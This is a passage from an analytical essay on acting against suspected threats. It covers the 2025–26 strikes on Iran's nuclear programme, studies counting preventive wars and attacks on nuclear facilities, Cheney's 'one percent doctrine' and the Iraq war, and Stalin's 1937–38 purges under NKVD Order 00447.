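The second war has lasted much longer. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but American aircraft struck again in June, and Iran retaliated with strikes on Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to the Associated Press' *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026). More American strikes followed in November. By early December, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. On 4 December, Trump said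 renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

Little is known about the current state of Iran's nuclear programme. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* summarises an IAEA report of 13 November 2026, in which the agency could not locate the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms at lower levels, and could not rule out that Iran had diverted material from peaceful use. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported that the agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in twenty years, and that the 2026 war had damaged nuclear facilities. The IAEA might therefore not know if Iran were building a bomb, though none of this proves that it is.

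The strikes probably destroyed a good deal of equipment, and Iran has not tested a weapon. But the attackers now know less about the uranium that worried them, and if Debs and Monteiro are right, this makes another attack on mere suspicion more likely. Inspections had limited this uncertainty, but Iran now argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while under threat of attack.

The same mistrust makes a settlement harder to reach. Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới* reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian says Iran has been attacked three times during negotiations, and that Iran wants a guarantee against further attacks before it resumes talks. It is hard to see who could give a guarantee that Iran would believe.

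Supporters of the strikes on Iran can point to their effect on other countries. The strategist Matthew Kroenig has argued that other governments must now expect an illegal weapons programme to bring a devastating confrontation with the United States. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* rejects the idea that bombing is a promising form of arms control. The strikes may discourage a government with no nuclear programme from starting one, but they may also convince a government that already has the expertise that only a bomb will keep it safe.

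### How often do states strike first out of fear?

Three cases chosen for their fame cannot show what usually happens, so some political scientists have tried to count early strikes. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter looked for wars since 1816 that were mainly preemptive and found only three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967.

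Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, found a much larger share by counting preemptive and preventive wars together. He used databases of the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997, which record who started each war and whether each state wanted to overturn the existing order or preserve it. If a state that wanted to preserve the order attacked one that wanted to overturn it, Lindley inferred that the attacker acted out of fear. Depending on the exact rule, 19 to 33 percent of the wars counted as preemptive or preventive, and his best estimate was 29 percent, or about 23 wars. The share rose from 15–18 percent in the nineteenth century to 30–39 percent after 1945.

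These percentages depend on a rough rule. Lindley did not examine what leaders said or believed, and he had no data on how imminent a threat was, so he could not separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. A state content with the existing order can also attack for profit or prestige, as some historians think Rome did.

Lindley's comparison of attackers' and victims' strength is more useful for judging dominant powers. On average, states that started preemptive or preventive wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked, measured by population, industry, energy use and military size. States that attacked to overturn the existing order had at least twice the power of their victims. This seems to conflict with Levy's view that weak states rarely fight preventive wars, although a state with fewer resources overall can still have a temporary military advantage. If Lindley's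 coding is sound, it is unusual for a dominant power to attack a weak rival out of fear, and Rome's treatment of Carthage is a poor guide to the typical preventive war.

### When do states attack nuclear programmes?

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps started a more focused count after Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. They collected every known attack on a nuclear facility since 1941 and every known case in which a government seriously considered one but held back. Including both kinds of case let them ask why some threatened states struck and others did not.

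Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that states were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. States were also more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, when they had a history of violent conflict with the target, when the target was highly autocratic, or when the two had conflicting foreign policy interests. Israel, for example, did not bomb Algeria's nuclear plants, although some observers suspected Algeria of wanting a bomb. Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the fact that the two countries had not fought a major war.

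The two researchers also concluded that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. That conclusion is about averages, and some of the cases Fuhrmann describes look different. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials worried that the world would condemn them. President George W. Bush refused Israel's request to bomb the Syrian reactor, which Israel then bombed itself. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but he refused because he expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country.

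In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) found that only two of the attacks in their data, Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria, had taken place in peacetime. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, so that reason no longer applied by June 2025.

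Doreen Horschig has since made a broader count in *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*, which covers 1942 to 2023. In an article for Lawfare, she put the total at 70 attacks on nuclear programmes. Seven came after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, more than in any earlier two-year period. Assassinations were the most common method, followed by air strikes. Her total is much higher mainly because it includes covert operations as well as attacks on buildings. The rise may be overstated, because governments try to hide covert operations and older ones may never have come to light.

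### Do the attacks delay a bomb?

Kreps and Fuhrmann also examined the consequences of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombers missed or planners did not know where the important facilities were. In 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's reactor research, and set production back by a few months. In the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi facilities survived because the United States did not know they existed.

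Strikes on nuclear programmes worked best when the target was still far from being able to build a bomb. A programme at that stage may depend on one reactor and foreign suppliers, which makes it relatively easy to cripple. But an early attack is also the hardest to justify in law, because no threat is imminent. If the attacker waits for strong evidence of danger, the target will be harder to destroy.

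Syria is the strongest case for striking early. Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007, before it began operating. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and is not known to have tried again. Few governments objected to the strike, although many had condemned the raid on Osirak. These different reactions support the Office of Net Assessment's view that past cases offered "confusing and contradictory lessons" about the world's tolerance for such attacks.

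Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief proposes that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the programme is, which may explain why Syria and Iraq turned out so differently. A state at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive, while one that has mastered the whole process of producing nuclear fuel may speed up. A state between these stages could do either. In 2011 she placed Iran in the most advanced group and thought an attack could hasten an Iranian bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps were sceptical for similar reasons in 2012, arguing that Iran had spread out its facilities, probably had secret ones and could rebuild them with its own experts.

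These forecasts deserve more weight than explanations invented afterwards, and they included much of the trouble that followed the 2025 strikes. But the most important prediction, that an attack would bring an Iranian bomb closer, remains untested.

### The alternative that nobody observed

Judging whether a strike worked requires comparing what happened after it with what would have happened without it, which no one can observe. If the target never builds a bomb, the attacker can claim success, although the target may never have intended to build one. Critics can blame the attack for a bomb the target does build, although it might have built one sooner if it had not been attacked.

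Comparing attacked states with those left alone only partly solves the problem, because attackers do not choose their targets at random. Suppose that 20 states have nuclear programmes. Ten are determined and each has a 60 percent chance of getting a bomb, while the other ten are half-hearted and each has a 10 percent chance. Attackers strike eight of the determined states and two of the half-hearted ones. Even if the strikes have no effect, five of the ten targets will get a bomb on average (8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1), compared with two of the ten states left alone (2 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.1). A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore wrongly suggest that strikes make a bomb more likely.

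The bias can also make strikes look too effective. Attackers prefer programmes that depend on a single facility, such as Syria's, and a programme that fragile might have failed anyway. Statistical controls can reduce such biases, but 16 attacks are too few to give precise estimates, especially for peacetime, where the conclusions rest on two raids by the same country.

Later events also make it hard to judge what the strikes achieved. Iraq did not get a bomb after the strike on Osirak, but largely because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and provoked a war that interrupted his programme. Syria fell into civil war four years after the strike on al-Kibar, and nobody can say whether it would otherwise have tried again.

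Investigators can establish whether a raid destroyed its target, and they can sometimes trace an effect through the decisions of the people involved. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal inspections had become untenable because of threats and "acts of aggression". The inspectors lost access to the bombed sites immediately after the bombing, so it is reasonable to think that the attack was a major cause of the loss of inspections, even though governments do offer convenient excuses. It is much harder to say whether Iran would have built a weapon if Israel had let the inspectors make their visit on 13 June 2025.

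The best evidence about a target's plans usually comes from its own records and officials, and it may take decades to emerge. Braut-Hegghammer was able to reassess the strike on Osirak thirty years later because new Iraqi sources had become available. No Carthaginian account of the war with Rome survives, so historians must infer Carthage's intentions from Greek and Roman writers.

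## Was the one percent doctrine a sound rule?

A government has to decide whether to strike a suspected enemy without seeing the enemy's records. In late 2001, American officials feared another attack but did not know where, when or how likely it was. Vice President Dick Cheney proposed a rule for acting without that knowledge. The rule starts from a defensible point about unlikely disasters, but his wording of it goes much further.

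### The briefing of November 2001

The journalist Ron Suskind tells the story in his book *The One Percent Doctrine* and read part of it aloud in PBS NewsHour's interview *The One Percent Doctrine*. In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet briefed Cheney and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, in the White House Situation Room. The CIA had learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Kandahar, Afghanistan, a few weeks before the attacks of 11 September. The scientists came from Ummah Tameer-e-Nau (UTN), nominally a relief charity, founded by a former official of Pakistan's atomic energy commission. In Democracy Now!'s *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind said the scientists and bin Laden had discussed whether al-Qaeda could get a nuclear weapon. Summaries of the book differ on the details. Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*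 mentions one scientist at a campfire, while South China Morning Post's *The One Percent Doctrine* mentions two.

In a passage of the book that the blogger Digby quotes, Cheney calls the danger a "low-probability, high-impact event" and at first admits that he is not sure how to deal with it. He then says that if there was even a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear bomb, the United States had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response". He adds that the question was not about analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence.

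Suskind was not in the room, so the wording rests on his reporting. Commonweal notes that his book follows events through Tenet's eyes, and Tenet's agency was in conflict with Cheney over how to use intelligence, so Tenet may have had reasons to remember Cheney as reckless. Cheney was also talking about one case, two months after the worst terrorist attack in history, but Suskind presented the remark as a doctrine that shaped American policy for years.

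### What the remark could mean

On a generous reading, Cheney meant only that a government should take unlikely catastrophes seriously. Taken literally, his rule requires a government to respond to a 1 percent chance of catastrophe exactly as it would to a certainty. Suskind stresses a different point. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, he said that the rule separates action from analysis and makes mere suspicion the standard for acting.

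A government would be making a serious mistake if it ignored a catastrophic threat because it was unlikely, so the generous reading of the one percent doctrine is right. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) gives the example of an attack that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would kill 500,000 people. The expected loss is 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000 deaths a year, which is more than the number who died on 11 September. That loss counts for even more if people mind a single disaster more than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. But the calculation depends on the 1 percent, and replacing it with 100 percent would raise the expected loss to 500,000 deaths a year.

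### Treating one percent as a certainty

Taken literally, the rule discards the probability of an attack, which should determine how much to spend and which remedy to choose. Suppose that an attack would cause a loss of 10,000 and a government can respond in the ways below. The last two columns show the cost of each response plus the expected loss that remains after it.

| Response | Cost | Share of risk removed | Total if the chance is 1% | Total if the attack is certain |
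|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 100 | 10,000 |
| Watch the suspects | 5 | 30% | 75 | 7,005 |
| Arrest the suspects | 50 | 60% | 90 | 4,050 |
| Invade the country that shelters them | 2,000 | 90% | 2,010 | 3,000 |

If the attack is certain, the government should invade. If the chance is 1 percent, it should watch the suspects. Invading at that chance is about twenty times worse than doing nothing. A government that treats 1 percent as a certainty will invade anyway, with an expected loss of 2,010 instead of the 75 expected from watching the suspects.

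On these numbers, watching is best when the probability is between about 0.2 and 1.5 percent, arrest between 1.5 and 65 percent, and invasion only above 65 percent.

Taken literally, the rule also doesn't help set priorities. If an intelligence service has 300 leads, with chances of being real that range from 1 to 60 percent, it has to treat them all as equally urgent. Agents who are following the weakest leads are then unavailable to follow the strongest.

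### A thousand suspicions

A government with 1,000 unrelated suspicions, each with a true chance of 1 percent, is in much the same position as the ruler with 1,000 suspects. If it acts on all of them, about 10 will be real threats and 990 will be groundless. An official might understandably still want to act on them all, because the chance that at least one is real is above 99.99 percent. An official who dismisses every suspicion will be right in about 99 percent of cases but will almost certainly miss a real threat.

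The 990 errors matter much less if acting means making a phone call than if it means making an arrest. New York, for example, asked the public to report anything suspicious. In the Brennan Center's *Chasing Ghosts Interview Transcript*, the political scientist John Mueller says the police went through tens of thousands of tips, and a reporter was told that none had led to a terrorist arrest. Most of the people reported probably never knew, but being on a watchlist is harder to ignore. The American terrorist watchlist has grown to 1.8 million names, and Cato Institute's *A Minuscule Possibility* cites a 2023 congressional report saying that many Americans had been misidentified, especially Muslims and Sikhs with common last names.

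Analysis can remove most of these errors before they do harm. Suppose the government first checks each of the 1,000 suspicions, and the checks confirm 90 percent of the real threats and clear 95 percent of the groundless ones. The government is left with 9 real threats and about 50 groundless ones, so the chance that a remaining suspicion is real rises from 1 percent to about 15 percent.

With the costs in the table, the government saves about 47,000 by making fewer arrests but loses about 6,000 because the checks wrongly clear one real threat that an arrest might have stopped. The checks are therefore worth making if they cost less than about 41 per suspicion and can be finished before anyone attacks. This is the main argument against acting without analysis.

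A government also cannot apply the rule without some analysis, because somebody has to judge that a threat has a 1 percent chance rather than one in a million. Otherwise, the rule covers anything an official can imagine.

### When the response is dangerous too

Suppose the United States had bombed Pakistani laboratories to stop the scientists. The attack might easily have had a 1 percent chance of bringing down Pakistan's government and leaving its nuclear weapons to extremists. Cheney's rule would then have both required the bombing and forbidden it, because Washington would have had to treat that outcome as a certainty too.

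The precautionary principle holds that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against a serious danger. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected to strong versions of it. If every option carries some risk of disaster, a principle that forbids such risks forbids every option, including doing nothing. In practice, people avoid the contradiction by noticing only some of the risks.

Stern and Wiener argue that the Bush administration adopted the precautionary principle for terrorism while rejecting it for climate change. Many European Greens did the opposite, demanding firm evidence before a war but not before a ban on a chemical. Stern and Wiener propose that governments judge counterterrorism and environmental measures by the same test, weighing how far a measure reduces the danger and any side benefits against its cost and the new dangers it creates.

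New dangers are common because terrorists adapt. They found other ways to attack planes after airports installed metal detectors, and built larger bombs after embassies put up concrete barriers. Israel stopped demolishing the homes of Palestinian militants' relatives after its own analysts found that the policy inspired more terrorism.

Protective measures can also kill people who have nothing to do with terrorism. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) cites an estimate that airport delays caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year by leading Americans to drive instead of fly. By comparison, Muslim extremists killed about 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones in the years after 2001. A precaution can therefore cause deaths on the same scale as the danger it addresses, although airport security may still have been justified,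 since it may have prevented attacks.

A threat can therefore be real without justifying a particular response. It may also have been reasonable, on the evidence available at the time, to guard against a threat that turns out to be imaginary.

### The best case for the rule

Cheney's defenders can point out that intelligence agencies often cannot tell a 1 percent chance from a 10 percent one. Stern and Wiener quote a list of weapons programmes that proved more advanced than analysts had thought, including those of the Soviet Union in 1949, India in 1974 and Iraq in 1991. If estimates tend to be too low, an official has reason to act on a chance that looks negligible. The damage from nuclear terrorism is also irreversible, so a government that waits for proof may get it only after a city has been destroyed.

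This is a good argument for small responses that are easy to undo. In the table, watching the suspects is better than doing nothing if the chance of an attack is above about 0.17 percent, while invasion is better than doing nothing only above about 22 percent. Suppose the intelligence is so poor that the true chance could be anywhere from 0.2 to 5 percent. Across that range, watching is worthwhile and invasion is not, so the government needs a better estimate only to decide on arrests, which become better than watching at about 1.5 percent.

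In the UTN affair, the argument would justify questioning the scientists, watching them, tracing their money and tightening security around Pakistan's nuclear material, because the government could stop and apologise if the suspicion proved groundless. Holding someone for years without charge is much harder to justify, because nobody can give those years back. The argument does not justify assassination or invasion, which are at least as irreversible as many of the harms they are supposed to prevent.

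A nuclear explosion in one city would be a terrible but finite loss. Some people would argue that the possible loss is unlimited, so any chance of it justifies any response, however harmful. But if the loss were infinite, any chance that the response would cause the same loss would also count infinitely, and the calculation would favour neither side.

### Iraq, 2003

The most serious charge against the doctrine is that it led to the war in Iraq. In September 2002, the Bush administration published a National Security Strategy that called for action against threats "before they are fully formed", even if the time and place of an attack were uncertain. The administration then argued that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was seeking nuclear ones and might give such weapons to terrorists. According to Stern and Wiener, Tenet called it a "slam dunk" that the weapons would be found. President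 George W. Bush said that Iraq had sought nuclear material from Niger, a claim that rested partly on a forged document. The British government said that Iraqi forces could deploy chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes.

Both governments also insisted that Saddam Hussein prove he had no such weapons, which was close to impossible. If he had handed some over, they would have suspected him of hiding more, and when he denied having any, he seemed to be stonewalling. Hans Blix, who led the United Nations weapons inspectors, later said that his team had only reported that Iraq could not answer every question about its arsenal. For the Bush administration, he said, "unaccounted for" meant "existing". This is the difficulty Debs and Monteiro identified, that a lack of evidence no longer reassures a state that fears secret weapons.

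After the invasion began in March 2003, the American government sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. The group reported that Iraq appeared to have "essentially destroyed" its capacity for weapons of mass destruction soon after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had closed its last biological weapons plant by 1996. A Senate committee later found that American agencies had told their intelligence collectors to look for details of Iraq's weapons, not to find out whether it had any. In Britain, the Butler inquiry found that the 45-minute claim had referred to battlefield weapons, but officials had dropped that qualification.

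Analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war. The Butler inquiry observed that memory of past failures can lead analysts to overestimate the next threat. Lowering the standard of evidence after a missed threat is therefore risky, because analysts may already be overestimating threats to avoid missing another.

The war soon proved far more expensive than the administration had suggested. The economists Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, whose figures Stern and Wiener reproduce, estimated that it had cost the United States, its allies and Iraq $428 billion by 2005, including a monetary value for deaths and injuries. They also estimated that the war had avoided $116 billion in costs, such as the expense of containing Saddam and the killings his regime would have committed. Neither figure includes the war's effect on oil prices or terrorism.

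The website Iraq Body Count had recorded roughly 24,000 civilian deaths by June 2005, while a household survey in *The Lancet* put the figure at around 100,000 by October 2004. American troops stayed until 2011, so the final totals were much higher.

In Stern and Wiener's example, removing a 1 percent annual chance of 500,000 deaths saves an expected 5,000 lives a year. If that danger had been real, a war that removed it completely would have needed about five years to offset 24,000 civilian deaths, and twenty years to offset 100,000. But there were no weapons to remove, so the war could at most have prevented a future programme.

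A cost-benefit analysis would not necessarily have stopped the war. Before the invasion, the economist Steven Davis and two colleagues produced an analysis that strongly favoured going to war. They expected about 35,000 deaths over thirty years, but by Wallsten and Kosec's count, about 32,000 people died in the first two to three years. Another economist, William Nordhaus, was more careful, estimating that the war would cost between about $100 billion and $1.9 trillion over a decade, depending mainly on its length and difficulty. A government that took his upper figure seriously would at least have had to ask how likely a long occupation was.

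In an interview for WBUR's *Behind Bush's War On Terror* (2006), Suskind argued that the one percent doctrine guided the policies that led to the Iraq war. There is some truth in this. Mueller and Stewart, in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, also believe that fear of a state giving terrorists a nuclear weapon was a major reason for the invasion. British prime minister Tony Blair said the September 11 attacks had changed how he thought about such dangers, although nothing linked Iraq to those attacks.

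The one percent doctrine would have justified attacking several countries, so it cannot by itself explain why the United States chose Iraq. The United States did not invade Pakistan, even though Cheney's remark was about Pakistani scientists and Pakistan already had nuclear weapons. It did not invade Iran or North Korea either. Greenwald (2006) complained that the administration had applied the doctrine arbitrarily and haphazardly.

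The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Stern and Wiener quote, thought that the danger from Iraq was too remote to justify the effort even if the inflated intelligence had been accurate. In his view, the war made sense only as part of a larger project to bring democracy and stability to the Middle East. Both governments emphasised democracy after they failed to find the weapons, but those later statements are weak evidence of their original motives. Other suggested motives include deterring hostile states and controlling oil.

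Tenet's "slam dunk" also suggests that officials thought the chance of finding weapons was far above 1 percent, so the war is a poor test of acting on a tiny probability. It is a better test of acting before the analysis is done. The doctrine probably mattered more in that respect, because it made weak evidence seem good enough to a government that already had several reasons to want the war.

### Was the security spending worth it?

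The United States also spent heavily at home. Mueller and Stewart calculated that by 2009, federal, state and local governments were spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security and related intelligence than in 2001. That figure excludes private spending, delays to passengers, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Mueller and Stewart assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public had already halved the risk, and that the new spending removed a further 45 percent of the original risk.

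They then asked how many attacks a year would have to be on the way for the spending to pay for itself. The answer is the cost divided by the product of the loss per attack and 0.45, which has the same form as the action threshold.

| Size of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed to justify the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Times Square car bomb (failed in 2010), had it worked | $100 million | 1,667 a year |
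| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | About 1 a year |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal, New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 30 years |

In the nuclear case, treating a small chance as a certainty turns a net loss into an apparent net gain. If the bomb has a 1 percent chance of going off each year, the spending prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × $5 trillion × 0.45 = $22.5 billion, which is $52.5 billion less than it costs. If the government treats the bomb as certain, the same spending against the same threat appears to bring a net gain of about $2.2 trillion.

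The 45 percent is a guess, and Mueller and Stewart meant it to be generous. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* shows that if security measures removed only 10 percent of the risk, it would take 7,500 attacks a year, each causing $100 million in losses, to justify spending $75 billion. The estimate also covers only the budget as a whole. Mueller and Stewart accept that some measures may be worth their cost and want the government to assess each one separately.

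Critics have mostly attacked a simpler argument by Mueller and others, that terrorism kills fewer Americans than bathtubs do. Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, defends the journalist Justin Fox's reply that such averages are misleading. Bathtub deaths barely change from year to year, but terrorism has a "fat-tailed" distribution, meaning that a few enormous attacks can account for most of the harm. Even fifty years without such an attack might therefore be weak evidence about the next year.

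This criticism is less of a problem for the break-even estimate, which doesn't depend on the future resembling the past average. It shows how often an attack of each size would have to happen. But a reader still has to judge whether a nuclear attack every thirty years is plausible, and a short history is a poor guide to that.

Mueller and Stewart reply that tornado deaths also vary widely from year to year, yet can still be analyzed sensibly. They also point to failed forecasts, such as the physicist Richard Garwin's 2007 estimate of a 20 percent annual chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city. If that had been the annual chance of a bomb at Grand Central, the security spending would have been worth six times its cost. Eleven years then passed without a nuclear explosion in a city, which would have had only about a 9 percent chance of happening if Garwin's figure were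 right. This is good evidence against his figure, but very weak evidence about whether the true chance is 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

Another objection is that attacks were rare because the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart examined 124 Islamist plots in the United States from 2001 to 2017, of which the authorities stopped 97. They judged most of the plotters inept, and estimated that without those arrests the death toll might have risen from about 6 a year to 12 or 18. They also estimated that the spending would have to save 11,797 lives a year to be justified. Nobody can count the plots that security deterred, but Mueller and Stewart doubt there were many, because a determined attacker could have chosen a shopping centre instead of an airport.

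They also argue that anyone who still fears nuclear terrorism should want the government to spend money on preventing it in particular, because a large general security budget is a poor substitute for that spending.

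## Why did Stalin's purges reach so many people who posed no threat?

Unlike officials in Washington who followed the one percent doctrine, Joseph Stalin by 1937 faced no independent courts or contested elections. In *The Great Terror, 1937-1938*, Werth counts more than one and a half million arrests by the NKVD, the Soviet security police, between August 1937 and November 1938, and about 690,000 death sentences. Very few of those arrested could have threatened a ruler who already controlled the party, the army and the police.

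After the Soviet archives opened in the 1990s, three economists argued that a calculating ruler who wanted only to stay in power might knowingly kill large numbers of harmless people if his police were bad at telling them from his enemies. Many writers have instead put Stalin's purges down to paranoia.

### The elite and everyone else

Stalin ran two overlapping purges. The purge of the elite began after an assassin killed Sergei Kirov, the party leader in Leningrad, on 1 December 1934. Stalin used the murder to justify trying and shooting his former rivals. In June 1937 he turned on the army, and the NKVD executed Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other senior commanders on a false charge of plotting with Germany. According to a 1956 speech by Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, the police arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the 1934 party congress and executed 848 (cited in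 Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007, *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*).

Some of these people at least had the standing to lead a coup, but the mass operations of 1937–38, which account for nearly all the deaths, mostly hit ordinary citizens. The NKVD kept the two groups apart even when it executed them. *Stalin's Terror* (McLoughlin and McDermott, 2003) reports that its Moscow squads shot party leaders, police officials and army officers at the Kommunarka state farm, and took ordinary prisoners to the nearby village of Butovo.

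The mass operations had two branches. NKVD Order 00447 covered criminals, former kulaks (peasants whom the state had classed as rich) and other "anti-Soviet elements", and it set limits on the number of victims for every region. Separate orders, with no central limits, covered nationalities with links to foreign countries, such as Poles, Germans and Latvians.

### How Order 00447 worked

On 3 July 1937, Stalin told regional party secretaries to have the most hostile of the returned kulaks and criminals shot, and to report within five days how many people they proposed to shoot or deport. Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the NKVD, met Stalin fifteen times that month and issued Order 00447 on 30 July. In *The Great Terror*, Gregory compares the order to a Soviet production plan for executions and prison terms instead of steel and trucks.

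*NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (Orton, 2023) gives the full list of targets, which included members of banned parties, former tsarist officials, clergy and horse thieves. Serving out a sentence gave no protection, since the first group on the list was former kulaks who had completed their punishment, gone home and supposedly continued to commit sabotage.

Yezhov divided the targets into two categories. The police were to shoot the "most active" and send the rest to camps or prisons for eight to ten years. Each region had a limit for each category. Moscow province had the highest combined limit, 35,000, while some small regions had only a few hundred. Yezhov also set a limit of 10,000 executions for people already in the camps.

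In each district, an NKVD team drew up a list of suspects from police files, had a superior approve it and made the arrests. Yezhov wanted the investigation to be "swift and simplified" but also to uncover all of the prisoner's criminal connections. A confession could replace other evidence, and interrogators usually obtained one by torture.

The team then sent the file, with a recommended sentence, to a troika, a panel of three that was normally made up of the regional NKVD chief, a party official and a prosecutor. The troika never saw the prisoner, heard no defence and allowed no appeal. On 9 October 1937, the Leningrad troika sentenced 658 people to death. Even if it sat for twelve hours, it had little more than a minute for each of them.

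Yezhov forbade the regions to exceed their limits without permission, though they could arrest fewer people or move someone from the first category to the second. But he also invited requests for higher limits, and regional chiefs concluded that failing to ask might look like sympathy for the enemy. In 1930, when the police were deporting and imprisoning kulaks to force the peasants onto collective farms, the party leadership had flatly refused such requests, and the police had finished with about 65,000 executions and camp sentences against a limit of 60,000.

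The table shows what happened to the limits of Order 00447. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin take the figures from the historians Marc Junge and Rolf Binner. The Politburo was the party's highest committee and by then approved whatever Stalin wanted.

| | Executions | Camp or prison terms |
|---|---|---|
| First limits, 30 July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 |
| Increases approved by the Politburo | 150,500 | 33,250 |
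| Increases approved within the NKVD alone | 129,655 | 170,960 |
| All approved limits | 356,105 | 397,210 |
| Outcome | 386,798 | 380,599 |

Executions rose to five times the first limit, while prison terms only doubled. Yezhov planned to shoot 28 percent of the victims, but the police shot half of all victims. Officials kept asking for permission, and only about 8 percent of the executions went beyond what somebody in Moscow or the NKVD had approved. A Hoover Institution essay describes the limits as forgotten, but that is true only of the first ones.

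These figures cover Order 00447 alone. The national operations added about 247,000 executions, and Werth's 690,000 death sentences cover all the operations. Gregory attributes 681,000 executions to Order 00447, but that is far above the figure in the table and is probably the total for all the operations.

### Five percent and ten innocents

Gregory and colleagues quote a remark from a published collection of archival documents in which Stalin tells citizens to report anything wrong that they see at work, because their reports are useful even if only 5 percent of them are right. They also quote a remark from the historian Jörg Baberowski's *Der Rote Terror* (2003), in which Stalin says that any communist might be a hidden enemy and that the goal is achieved "even if only 5 percent of those killed are truly enemies".

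The remark about reports is better documented and much less extreme than the remark about killing, which implies that nineteen innocent deaths are acceptable for every enemy killed. An honest police force could check a report before anyone came to harm. In 1937, though, the difference between the two remarks was smaller than it looks, because a report could easily lead to an arrest, and about 85 percent of the people the NKVD arrested that year were sent to a camp or shot.

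Yezhov told his officials in March 1937 that it was "better that ten innocent people should suffer than one spy get away" (Simon Sebag Montefiore, *Stalin: The Court of the Red Tsar*, 2003). The quotation is best read as evidence of an attitude: Stalin and Yezhov knew that the police would kill innocent people, and they had decided that this mattered less than missing an enemy. Taken literally, it implies acting against anyone with about a 9 percent chance of being a spy, which is a higher threshold than Cheney's 1 percent, but Yezhov's officers were not estimating probabilities.

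The leadership had shown more concern about punishing the wrong people in 1930. The Politburo complained that local officials were treating peasants of average means as kulaks, and the supreme court objected to death sentences without evidence. The police examined tax records when a peasant claimed to be too poor to be a kulak. During the mass operations, relatives protesting a prisoner's innocence sent the prosecutor's office 50,000 to 60,000 letters a month, and no commission looked into them.

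### A ruler who knows that most of his victims are harmless

The model by Gregory, Schröder and Sonin starts from the idea that a dictator can keep his policies and get rid of the people who oppose them, while a democratic politician changes his policies to suit the voters.

Suppose a share α of the population are enemies, who would join a revolt if it had a chance of success. The ruler falls if enemies make up more than a share θ of the population, so a secure ruler has a high θ. He knows roughly how many enemies there are but not who they are. His police label each person an enemy or harmless, and each label is correct with probability ρ, which is above one half.

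The police correctly label a share ρα of the population as enemies and wrongly label a share (1 − ρ)(1 − α). Among all the people with the enemy label, the proportion who really are enemies is therefore:

q = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α))

If the ruler removes a share m of the population, choosing only people with the enemy label, he removes qm real enemies. That leaves α − qm enemies in a population of 1 − m. He is safe once (α − qm) / (1 − m) is no higher than θ, and the smallest m that achieves this is:

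m* = (α − θ) / (q − θ)

If α is already below θ, he has no reason to remove anyone.

Suppose 10 percent of the population are enemies and the ruler can survive if 5 percent are, so α = 0.10 and θ = 0.05. The table compares good police with poor ones. Except in the second row, its figures are shares of the original population.

| | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| People the police label as enemies | 14% | 34% |
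| Proportion of them who really are enemies (q) | 68% | 21% |
| People the ruler has to remove (m*) | 8.0% | 32.1% |
| Real enemies among those removed | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Harmless people among those removed | 2.6% | 25.5% |

The number of enemies is the same in both columns. With poor police, the ruler removes nearly four harmless people for every enemy, and he knows the proportion. The central claim of the published article, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011), is likewise that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not his enemies.

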